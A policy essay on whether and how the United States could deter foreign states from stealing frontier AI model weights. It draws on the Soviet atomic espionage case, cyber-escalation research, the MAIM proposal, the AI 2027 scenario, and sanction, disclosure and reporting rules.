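The penalties the United States has so far imposed for stealing AI secrets would do little to deter a large state. A theft of frontier weights might provoke a much harsher response, such as sabotage of the thief's data centers or even military force. The threat of such retaliation could deter a state that is undeterred by sanctions, but it would also make a theft dangerous for everyone else. Espionage has rarely led to force, though, and weights would have to be very different from other secrets for their theft to do so.

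### Why a theft might count as more than spying

Kurosaki argues that weights are a capability, not just information about one. Fighter-jet plans are useless without factories, test pilots and years of work, whereas stealing a finished model is more like smuggling out a working weapon.

A government whose model weights are stolen can take away the thief's benefit only by stopping the thief from using the copy, which means attacking computers on the thief's territory. After ordinary spying, it can change its codes, recall its agents or redesign the compromised equipment. Even a government with no interest in punishment might therefore want to attack, which is probably the main reason weight theft could escalate when other thefts haven't.

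The victim might also believe it had lost a decisive lead. Generous and colleagues warn that a lead of several months could become a massive strategic advantage, and that an "AI gap" could lead to strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure. They add that nobody knows where states would draw their red lines.

This part of the argument depends on the size of the lead. Free models catch up so quickly that few models on sale today have a large enough lead. An unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research might have one. Even then, a theft narrows the gap without putting the victim behind, and the owner is probably already training its next model.

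A break-in could also look worse than it is. A hacker who can copy weights can often corrupt or delete them too, so a company that finds an intruder may not know whether the aim was theft or sabotage. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of a possible crisis between the United States and China, describes a similar danger, that one side may mistake the other's spying for preparation for an attack. Officials might assume the worst during a standoff over Taiwan, when investigators may have less time than usual to work out what the intruder intended.

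Governments that catch spies have long responded with expulsions, trials and prisoner swaps. When they use force, they mostly use it against whoever is doing the spying rather than the country behind it. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, and North Korea seized the USS *Pueblo*, an intelligence ship, in 1968. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. The United States did not openly use force over any of the big hacks of the past decade, including the one that reportedly reached Donald Trump's phone.

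### What the United States did about the stolen atomic bomb

The Soviet theft of the atomic bomb's design is the best historical test of whether weight theft could lead to retaliation or conflict, because Americans regarded the bomb as decisive and the theft helped end their monopoly.

Soviet intelligence had several sources inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The most valuable was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with a British team. In June 1945 Fuchs gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, the type the United States dropped on Nagasaki two months later. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also passed on information. The first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, closely copied the American design. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the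 Soviet Union a year or two in building it.

The United States learned about the theft in stages. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk, defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa with documents that exposed a spy ring, including a British nuclear physicist. From late 1946, American codebreakers found signs of spies in the Manhattan Project while working on old Soviet telegrams, in a project now known as Venona. They did not identify Fuchs until about September 1949, the month an American plane picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test.

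A British court sentenced Fuchs to 14 years in prison, the maximum, and in 1953 the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who had recruited Greenglass. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, partly because a trial would have exposed Venona.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, break off relations or impose a penalty specifically for the theft of atomic bomb designs. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, and the American arsenal grew greatly over the next decade. But this buildup was a response to the Soviet bomb, and Truman would probably have done much the same if Soviet scientists had designed it without help.

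In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the US secretary of the navy, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. These people were alarmed that a rival was getting the bomb, by whatever means, but in each case the United States did not attack.

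So even the theft of the most important military secret of its time did not lead to the use of force. But restraint was easier because codebreakers identified Fuchs only after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb, when an attack could no longer have kept it from getting one. An AI company might notice a theft within hours, while the thief was still setting up the copy and sabotage could still prevent or delay its use. There would be little time to act, because weights are usable within days or weeks, whereas the Soviet Union needed four years to turn the stolen design into a bomb.

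Truman also had worse options than a president would have today. The United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947, and the Red Army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. A president today could secretly order a malware attack on a data center at much lower risk. The atomic case is therefore good evidence that a weight theft wouldn't start an open war, but much weaker evidence that it wouldn't lead to covert sabotage.

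### Surveys, wargames and records of past hacking

Political scientists have tested how people respond to cyberattacks, mostly with hypothetical scenarios. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about attacks that had the same consequences but were carried out by hacking, conventional weapons or nuclear weapons. Respondents were less willing to retaliate against hacking. According to Good Authority, a political science site, support was only 42 percent when the cyberattack killed thousands of Americans, although people were very willing to fight when conventional or nuclear weapons killed as many. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of secret attacks, finds no clear explanation for this reluctance, since people react to cyber and conventional terrorism in psychologically similar ways.

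This evidence suggests the public would be even less eager to retaliate for weight theft, which kills nobody, but an experiment by Leal and Musgrave makes that less certain. They found that Americans wanted harsher retaliation as the damage grew, and chose the same retaliation for billions of dollars in losses as for several deaths. Whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military mattered less (The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022)). A stolen frontier model could easily cost its owner billions. However, researchers can tell survey respondents how large the damage is, whereas after a real theft the owner would still have a working model and experts would argue for months about the loss.

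Wargames also point toward restraint. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a set of games and a follow-up survey of 800 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent chose more escalatory options. In the games, players representing Beijing tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. Jensen and Valeriano's *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (2019) concludes from similar simulations and surveys that hacking gives leaders an alternative to military force. If so, an American cyberattack on the thief's data centers might end the dispute instead of starting a war.

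Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a larger war game about hacking and nuclear weapons with 580 players. Players who feared that an enemy could hack their nuclear systems did not rush to launch first. The greater danger came from players who trusted their own hacking tools and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's arsenal. The game did not involve AI theft, but it suggests that the most dangerous result of a theft could be what the thief does later. For example, a government might become overconfident if a stolen model helped it find a way into a rival's nuclear command system.

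The historical data fit the experiments. In a 2019 Cato Institute paper, Valeriano and Jensen examined cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that they had not led to escalation, and that attacks neither provoked nor deterred further attacks. That year Schneider described an "emerging consensus" that cyberattacks are not unusually escalatory (Marks, 2019, *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*). But Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, still call whether cyberattacks cause escalation one of the most debated questions in the field.

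A record of hacks without a war also can't rule out a small risk of one. If a dataset contained 300 hacks and none led to a war, a standard statistical rule would still allow a true risk as high as 3/300, or 1 percent per hack. That would be alarming for a state that planned to steal every new model. And because none of the incidents was a theft of frontier weights, adding more like them would not settle how a government would react to such a theft.

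The studies are least informative about a crisis between great powers, where escalation would matter most. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that nobody has seen how hacking affects a military crisis between nuclear-armed equals. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* adds that surveys and simulations with American participants are a poor substitute for that evidence.

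Not all the reasons for past restraint apply to weight theft. According to *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), states find cyber operations less threatening because they are covert, temporary and cause no casualties. Weight theft is also covert and causes no casualties, but its effects are permanent. The paper also argues that hacking can relieve pressure in calm periods but speed up a war in an acute crisis, because surprise cyberattacks become tempting once war looks likely. A government might therefore tolerate a theft in a calm period but treat the same theft as the start of a war during a crisis.

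### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a different kind of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that no great power would let a rival become the only owner of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and if every state expected this, none would make an all-out bid for dominance. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other.

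MAIM is meant to deter states from building a dangerous AI, so the state making the threat is usually the one that is behind. The paper gives an example of an escalation ladder, from the mildest action to the most severe:

| Level | Actions |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, secretly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
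| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centers or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues place weight theft one step above ordinary espionage but below an open cyberattack, and they don't explain why. The placement is odd because theft leaves the project running, unlike everything else at that level or higher. But theft does spoil a bid for dominance, since the leader no longer has the only copy of the weights.

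The ladder also presents weight theft as a worried rival's response to a threatening project, and the paper never proposes punishing it. The paper calls security that could keep out a superpower implausible. Building it could take years and would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. The paper instead favors protecting weights from terrorists and insiders, and it treats a public leak of a dangerous model as a greater concern than theft by a superpower. It does suggest that companies announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors, whether or not they do. A thief who believed this might not trust its copy with anything important, so the copy would be worth less.

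Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered several criticisms of the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had argued that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the state carries on, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions to everyone if it ignored growing pressure. This is reasonable, but it is mostly a case for slowing a rival down and doesn't show that the rival would decide not to try.

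Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that nuclear deterrence depends on reliable retaliation and on knowing who attacked, and that MAIM may lack both. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage happens before the danger arises rather than in response to an attack, so the saboteur doesn't need to attribute anything. That is true for the saboteur, but the victim may want revenge without knowing who was responsible, and could retaliate against the wrong country.

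Other critics focus on timing and poor information. David Abecassis argues that once AI systems do all the research on their successors, superintelligence might arrive within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years and that red lines can be vague, noting that nobody has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. The comparison is not very reassuring, because progress inside an AI company is harder to see than a blackout. Rehman and colleagues also fear that bad intelligence would cause premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja blame that danger on the AI race itself and say that MAIM's inspections and talks would reduce it. They may be right about the inspections, but preparing sabotage in advance also makes it easier for a state to act on a false alarm.

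Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, Delaney estimates a 60 percent chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent. These numbers are one researcher's guesses, but they show that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) depends on several uncertain steps. Delaney adds that China might not attack at all if it can keep stealing American weights, because the United States may then never get far enough ahead to frighten it.

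### A fictional theft in February 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, is fiction, but it describes a weight theft and the response in unusual detail. An invented American company, OpenBrain, has an unreleased model called Agent-2 that triples the pace of its AI research. Events then unfold as follows:

1. OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government. China's leaders recognize its importance and order their spies to steal it.
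2. Early one morning, an AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network notices an unusual transfer. The company tells the White House.
3. Officials see clear signs of a state operation, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.
4. The president authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, China's leading AI company. They do little damage, because China has already cut its main AI site off from outside networks.
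5. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan while DeepCent gets its copy running.
6. By August, the White House has asked the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centers. In Beijing, doves want to steal again, and hawks want action against Taiwan, which makes most American AI chips.

The decision to steal is easy to believe, since no free model could replace Agent-2. The quick discovery is optimistic but possible, because moving terabytes could well set off an alarm, though the alarm comes too late to save the weights.

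Attribution is too easy in the scenario. Evidence that a state stole the model does not show which state did it, and Russia is also trying to steal the same model. American intelligence might identify the thief from other sources, but it would probably need longer than the scenario suggests.

The cyberattacks on DeepCent are more plausible than the record of weak sanctions suggests. The president could order them in secret, without giving up a trade deal, and they could keep China from using what it stole. US Cyber Command already disrupts foreign hackers, though a leading company's data centers would be a much bigger target. The attacks' failure is also believable, because a government planning such a theft would expect retaliation and prepare for it.

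The military movements around Taiwan are the part of the scenario with the least evidence behind them. None of the hacks that the United States blamed on China in the past decade led to similar movements, and wargames suggest that a cyberattack would more often replace a military response than lead to one. But the scenario assumes that AI has become the administration's second-highest priority and that the chips come from Taiwan. Military movements are possible under those assumptions, but otherwise the response would probably be more like the one to Salt Typhoon. The plans for strikes are less significant than they seem, because armed forces plan for many wars they never fight. Even in the scenario, the United States and China do not go to war over the theft.

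### Whether fear of war restrains the thief

A state might decide not to steal the weights because it fears retaliation or war. In the earlier invented example, the theft has an expected gain of $4.8 billion after costs. If a major war would cost the thief $10 trillion, the theft is no longer worthwhile when the chance of it causing that war exceeds about one in 2,000. Even a very small risk of war could therefore deter a state that took it seriously.

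Leaders probably do not think this way. They may treat a one-in-2,000 chance as zero, and they have no data to correct them. By the statistical rule above, it would take about 6,000 comparable thefts without a war to show that the risk was below that level. Leaders do have decades of experience in which spying led to expulsions rather than military strikes.

The threat is also hard to believe because a war would hurt the victim as much as the thief. Karl Mueller discusses this problem for attacks on AI projects in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks nuclear weapons do much to discourage large attacks. But some limited or ambiguous attacks would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, although nobody can be sure in advance which ones. Quietly copying weights destroys nothing and would almost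 certainly be one of them.

Fear of escalation probably affects how a state steals weights more than whether it does. A careful state would avoid damaging the owner's systems, stay away from military networks and postpone the operation during a crisis. It might also keep its copy hidden. These precautions lower the risk of war but don't make the weights any safer from theft.

### Whether a theft could calm a rival

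The opposite claim, that a successful theft could make war less likely, comes from the theory of preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Even a state that is neither greedy nor irrational may do this, because its rising rival cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this to AI and calls it the power shift problem. A promise that the United States makes today may not bind it once AI has made it far more powerful.

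Suppose the leaders of a state that is behind in AI rate possible futures from 0 to 100. They give 50 to staying roughly level with their rival, 10 to the rival gaining a decisive lead, and 25 to a war now. If d is the chance they see of the rival gaining that lead while they wait, waiting is worth 50 − 40d, so they prefer war when d is above 62.5 percent. At 70 percent, waiting is worth 22 and they would attack, but if stealing the rival's best model lowered d to 40 percent, waiting would be worth 34 and they would prefer it to war.

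Several writers on MAIM accept some version of this. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. Mueller thinks that China might be content to let the United States get there first, copy what it can and then put the technology to better use. In that case an attack would be counterproductive and espionage would be a priority. On this view, perfect security for American weights could have a dangerous side effect, because it would close off the peaceful way of catching up. (Peaceful, at least, compared with missiles.)

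The victim's reaction could undo the effect of the theft. But losing a lead is much less bad for the victim than a war. If its leaders rate the same futures in the same way, they would attack only if they thought the thief was more than 62.5 percent likely to gain a decisive lead of its own, which is unlikely if the thief has fewer chips. The United States behaved in roughly this way after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

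The calming effect has other limits. A stolen model reassures a state only if the state can run it at a useful scale. In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent has Agent-2 but still advances at half of OpenBrain's pace because it lacks chips, and by August the Chinese government is again discussing Taiwan. Stolen models also go out of date, so a state that relies on them has to keep stealing, and each new attempt risks discovery and misunderstanding. In the scenario, the reassurance ends suddenly when the United States catches China's last spy.

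Leaving weights unprotected to reassure a rival would be a poor policy, because criminals and terrorists could take them too, and the rival might suspect that the best model was somewhere else. Patell and Guest propose that the United States instead show more directly that it does not intend to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A modest amount of reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack, because a real rival would be unsure whether AI can provide the power to crush it, whether the United States is close to getting that power and how it would use it. Such promises would be hard to believe if the rival were certain that the United States would soon have that power.

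### How more capable AI would change the risk

As models improve, a thief has more to gain and will accept more risk. In the invented example, if the copy were worth $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the thief would tolerate a risk of war of about one in 200 instead of one in 2,000. The victim would also lose more, so it would have a stronger reason to destroy the copy before the thief could use it. If AI systems begin to design their successors, delaying a rival by a few weeks could matter enough to make sabotage attractive.

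Nuclear weapons limit how decisive any lead in AI can be. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even superhuman AI could not give a state high confidence of destroying a well-prepared nuclear arsenal in a first strike, because submarines would still be hard to find, decoys would work, and nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions. If he is right, neither country would have to go to war, China to stop the United States from getting ahead or the United States over a stolen model.

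Mueller points out that even a false belief that a rival is about to gain overwhelming power could lead to an attack, and advises a leading country not to exaggerate what its AI will do for its military. That advice may be hard to follow, because AI companies attract investors by promising enormous power, and officials who want to deter theft have a reason to describe weights as vital to national survival. Such descriptions make a harsh response to a theft more believable, but they also give a rival more reason to want a copy.

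## What a stated policy of punishing weight theft would need

The United States has many ways to punish a state that steals AI weights, but it has not announced when it would use them. A credible announcement would raise r, the thief's estimate of the chance of a response. In the invented example, doubling r from 0.3 to 0.6 halves the penalty needed to deter the theft, from about $33 billion to $17 billion.

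### How experts came to rank deterrence first

Gekker and colleagues interviewed five of the 30 specialists they had invited and drew up about 60 possible projects for improving AI security. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society then added more ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage came first with a score of 46.89, just ahead of sharing intelligence with AI companies at 46.75. The chapter on deterrence is labeled "Importance #10", but the ranking tables in the appendix indicate that this is a mistake.

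The scores exceed 5 because Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings to a much steeper scale, on which a 5 counts as 100, a 4 as 10 and a 3 as 1. That favors projects that a few people consider vital. The published figures for the deterrence strategy fit only one set of ratings: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. Those ratings average 4.0 on the original scale, while intelligence sharing, worked out the same way, averages 4.3. So deterrence's first place depends on the choice of scale and on nine people's ratings, though it is still clearly near the top.

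Three of the authors, including Gekker, work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI developers. Irregular could gain business from several of the paper's recommendations, such as security audits, but it doesn't sell deterrence policy, so the conflict of interest matters less here.

Gekker and colleagues found that the US government had made no clear commitment to punish attacks on privately owned AI systems, and that no office was responsible for writing such a policy. Officials' later statements and an April 2026 White House memo mostly concern distillation. According to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026), the memo left the government and industry to work out how to hold distillers accountable. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported that in July the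 Treasury secretary threatened sanctions against Chinese developers.

No official appears to have said publicly how the government would respond to a theft of weights. In late November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was still recommending that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction". Ten days later Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, urged the government to treat AI companies' security as a national responsibility.

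### A classified plan and a public warning

Gekker and colleagues propose a detailed, largely classified plan to guide the agencies that have to act, and a short public statement to warn foreign governments. The statement would be based on the plan but deliberately less specific.

Both need a trigger, a definition of the act that leads to a response. Such a definition can easily miss weight theft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which the chamber's foreign affairs committee approved unanimously in April, mentions model weights in its opening section. But as introduced, the bill defines an attack in terms of "querying" a model to replicate it or to build or improve another one. A hacker can copy the weights without querying the model, so the bill arguably doesn't cover the theft. Congress had not passed it by mid-November, when Hansen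 (2026) was still calling for its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

A better trigger might be taking an American company's weights without permission, or knowingly using stolen weights, by any method and for any purpose. This would cover insiders, and states that buy the weights from a contractor after the theft. It would also avoid the main weakness of the 2015 agreement with China, which banned only theft for commercial advantage.

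The plan should also name the person who decides and set a deadline for the decision. The State Department, Treasury, Commerce Department, Pentagon and intelligence agencies would all have a say, and the Treasury's resistance to sanctions in 2018 showed that one department can stop a response. A deadline makes it harder for officials to drop the matter without a decision, though it doesn't force the president to punish anyone.

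Finally, the plan needs responses that fit the act. Gekker and colleagues would treat weight theft, sabotage of data centers, attacks on suppliers and coercion of employees as separate categories, without tying each to a fixed penalty. But without fixed penalties, a government could settle for a token one, the danger Baliga and colleagues identified. The plan could reduce that danger by setting a minimum penalty for a proven theft of frontier weights.

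### What each power requires

| Power | Who decides | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indictment | Prosecutors and a grand jury | Probable cause that a particular person committed a crime | Foreign hackers rarely stand trial |
| Entity List | A committee of government departments, by majority vote | "Reasonable cause to believe", from specific facts, that the target threatens US security or foreign policy interests | Companies can set up new subsidiaries |
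| Emergency-powers sanctions | The president | A declared national emergency over a foreign threat, and a target that fits the order | China can retaliate against US industry |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | The president, through the State Department | A foreigner who knowingly engaged in, benefited from or significantly supported a significant theft of trade secrets | An intelligence service has little to lose |
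| Expulsion of diplomats | The president or State Department | No proof, and no stated reason | The other state usually expels as many |
| Cyber operation | The president, or the defense secretary with delegated authority | Access to the thief's computers | It may fail or escalate the dispute |

Most of these powers work better against companies and individuals than against a spy agency, which has few American assets to freeze and can buy chips through front companies.

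The Entity List would not stop a listed firm from renting computing power. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department does not consider cloud services items it can control under the export rules. A firm without enough chips to run a stolen model could rent them abroad or from an American company. CNAS recommends a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would close this gap.

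The emergency powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which is also the basis for Obama's 2015 order on hacking. The government can still use that order. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, the order covers hacking that takes economic resources for commercial advantage. A spy agency that steals a model for codebreaking isn't seeking commercial advantage, and an insider who copies the weights onto a hard drive may not have hacked anything. The president could cover both cases with a new order written for weight theft, and drafting it in advance would save weeks.

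### From a discovered theft to a decision

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine such a theft in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. An American company has developed an extremely capable model and plans to pause until it has adequate safeguards. With an insider's help, a foreign power steals the weights and uses them to build more powerful AI. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the government would have "few options" by then, so they concentrate on prevention. They don't discuss how to punish the thief.

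Suppose a similar theft happened under a policy of the kind described above. The times, probabilities and deadline here are invented.

1. Within hours, the company notices a huge transfer from an employee's account. It closes the account, saves its logs and calls the FBI.
2. The same day, officials check whether the files are still passing through a server that Cyber Command could disable. The copying has already finished.
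3. On day 3, engineers confirm that the complete weights have left the network, which meets the trigger. The national security adviser gives the agencies two weeks to recommend a response.
4. On day 10, the employee has fled the country, and analysts think it 60 percent likely that a particular state was behind the theft.
5. On day 17, the president expels several of that state's diplomats and privately warns its government that sanctions may follow.
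6. On day 40, intercepted payments raise the probability to 90 percent. The president names the state publicly and sanctions the companies that have received the copy.

The policy would have to set in advance how much certainty each response requires. Under Baliga and colleagues' rule, if the relative benefit of punishing the culprit (y) is 0.5 for expulsions and 0.2 for sanctions, the thresholds are 50 and 80 percent. An estimated 60 percent chance that the suspected state is responsible would therefore justify expelling diplomats but not imposing sanctions.

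Acting early could also spoil the investigation, because the expulsions might prompt the other state's spies to stop the payments that would later have proved its involvement. But waiting lets the thief use the model. If the copy's value falls steadily to zero over four months, as assumed earlier, a thief who starts using it at once will have gained more than half of the total benefit by day 40.

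Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills, which would expose some of these problems before a real theft. Officials might find, for example, that nobody at the company is cleared to hear the intelligence, or that the Treasury and the Commerce Department each expect the other to act.

### When the company would rather stay silent

The sequence above depends on the company calling the FBI, but a company worried about how its customers and shareholders would react might tell nobody. In the invented example, if companies report only half of the thefts they discover, the chance that the government learns of a theft falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the penalty needed to deter it doubles to about $67 billion.

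US disclosure rules leave large gaps. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The theft of a leading model's weights would probably qualify, but the company makes that judgment itself and doesn't have to name a culprit. The attorney general can delay the disclosure to protect national security, which would give officials time to prepare a response. Private companies generally have no such duty to disclose.

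California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A quiet theft by an intelligence service would normally not qualify. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the federal government who held their weights and how they protected their models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

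European rules cover the theft more directly. Developers that signed the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the loss of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. An unlisted American company that signed might therefore have to report a theft to the AI Office even though no federal law clearly required it to tell the US government.

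The House bill on model theft would set up a fast, confidential channel for companies to report attacks to the Commerce Department, but using it would be voluntary. The bill would bar the government from publishing a company's confidential information without its permission. That might persuade more companies to report attacks, but it would also let a company withhold the evidence that the public and allies would most want to see.

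Companies would probably accept a duty to report thefts more readily if the reports stayed secret. Congress could require them to notify the government within a day of discovering a theft, and leave public disclosure for later. In return, companies could get help with the investigation and some protection from lawsuits. Gekker and colleagues also want a deterrence policy to define what companies owe the government and what help they can expect. Wasil and colleagues would go further by placing government auditors inside AI companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. An auditor might notice a theft that managers wanted to hide, though companies would worry about giving another person access to their secrets.

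### Phased sanctions and the problem of a finished theft

Just Security sets out a three-stage plan for punishing Chinese companies that distill American models:

- The Commerce Department would add DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to the Entity List.
- The president would declare an emergency, stop American cloud companies from renting those companies computing power for AI training, and freeze the assets of individuals and account brokers involved in distillation.
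- If the companies still didn't stop, the president would freeze their assets too and threaten foreign cloud providers that served them.

CNAS proposes a similar sequence, starting with the intermediaries who sell access to American models. It also proposes that the State Department privately tell Beijing and the developers in advance what conduct would trigger sanctions. A private warning would suit weight theft too, because a government can back down more easily if it hasn't been threatened in public.

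Just Security acknowledges that China could restrict exports of rare earths, which the United States lacks the capacity to process, and that later stages would disrupt businesses that rely on Chinese AI. Critics also call American developers hypocritical, because they trained their models on data from websites that may not have allowed it. Just Security replies that copyright owners can sue those developers in American courts, and that the government has a separate security interest in keeping the models' capabilities from China's military. The charge is even weaker for stolen weights, because their owner never made them public.

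A more serious problem arises if officials use this plan for weight theft. The stages get harsher only if the companies carry on, which makes sense for distillation because it is ongoing and they can stop. But a theft is complete once the state has copied the weights. The state can then promise never to do it again, keep the copy and avoid the later stages, so a state planning a theft would count only the mildest penalty in L. Lifting the sanctions is also difficult, because nobody can verify that the state has deleted its copy.

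A policy on weight theft should therefore impose its main penalty for the theft itself. Later penalties could depend on what the thief then chooses to do with the copy, such as giving it to domestic companies or using it to attack American networks.

### Precision, credibility and escalation

If the United States publicly promised a specific penalty for a specific act, other governments would know what to expect, but they might also learn what they could do without being punished. A threat that covered only complete copies of released models, for example, might encourage a state to steal an unfinished one. A president who failed to carry out the threat would also lose credibility. A vague threat avoids both problems, but a state that has seen earlier threats go unenforced may ignore it. A reasonable compromise would be to define the forbidden act broadly, promise a minimum penalty and leave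 the maximum open.

The minimum penalty should be one the president would impose even during a trade truce. Suppose the United States threatens a $100 billion penalty, but the thief sees only a 5 percent chance that it will follow through. With q at 0.6 and a at 0.8, the expected penalty is $2.4 billion, which is not enough to deter a theft with an expected net gain of $4.8 billion. A $20 billion penalty with a 60 percent chance of follow-through would deter it, because the expected penalty is about $5.8 billion. The smaller threat also carries less risk of escalation.

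A public promise to sabotage the thief's data centers would increase the risk of escalation and encourage the thief to disconnect them from outside networks first. A government could include sabotage in its classified plan but refer publicly only to "other measures".

Gekker and colleagues warn that a public threat might also show other states how valuable and how vulnerable the weights are. Advertising their value would probably do little harm, because foreign intelligence services already target American AI, as Gekker and colleagues report. In the invented example, a warning that doubled r would backfire only if it also raised the thief's estimate of the copy's value from $10 billion to more than $19.6 billion. Advertising their vulnerability could do more damage, so officials should avoid saying that they need the policy because companies can't keep states out, although much of this is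 already public in RAND's security levels.

### What a state would get for holding back

A threat also needs a promise not to punish states that don't steal. Careless accusations and chip controls that tighten regardless of what China does both undermine that promise. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot AI of copying from Anthropic but also defended open AI models. That distinction could help, because it suggests that Chinese developers can avoid punishment by changing how they train their models.

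The United States could make the promise explicit, for example by saying that Chinese companies may keep buying certain chips as long as they don't use stolen weights. But it limits chip sales partly to stay ahead in AI, so it would give up some of its lead in exchange for restraint it can't observe. China might also doubt that the next president would keep the bargain.

Some experts doubt that China would hold back anyway. In testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) reported hearing less optimism about Chinese restraint than in the past. Lohn says the Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology. If so, a promise with no practical benefit attached would probably achieve little.

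The two countries could also agree not to steal each other's weights for any purpose. Wasil and colleagues recommend unofficial talks between experts, who could explore this idea before either government committed to it. The United States would give up little, because anyone can already download many of China's best models. China would give up much more and would probably want something in return, such as chips or a promise not to sabotage its data centers. If China received chips, it could count them, but the United States could never be sure that China hadn't stolen any weights.
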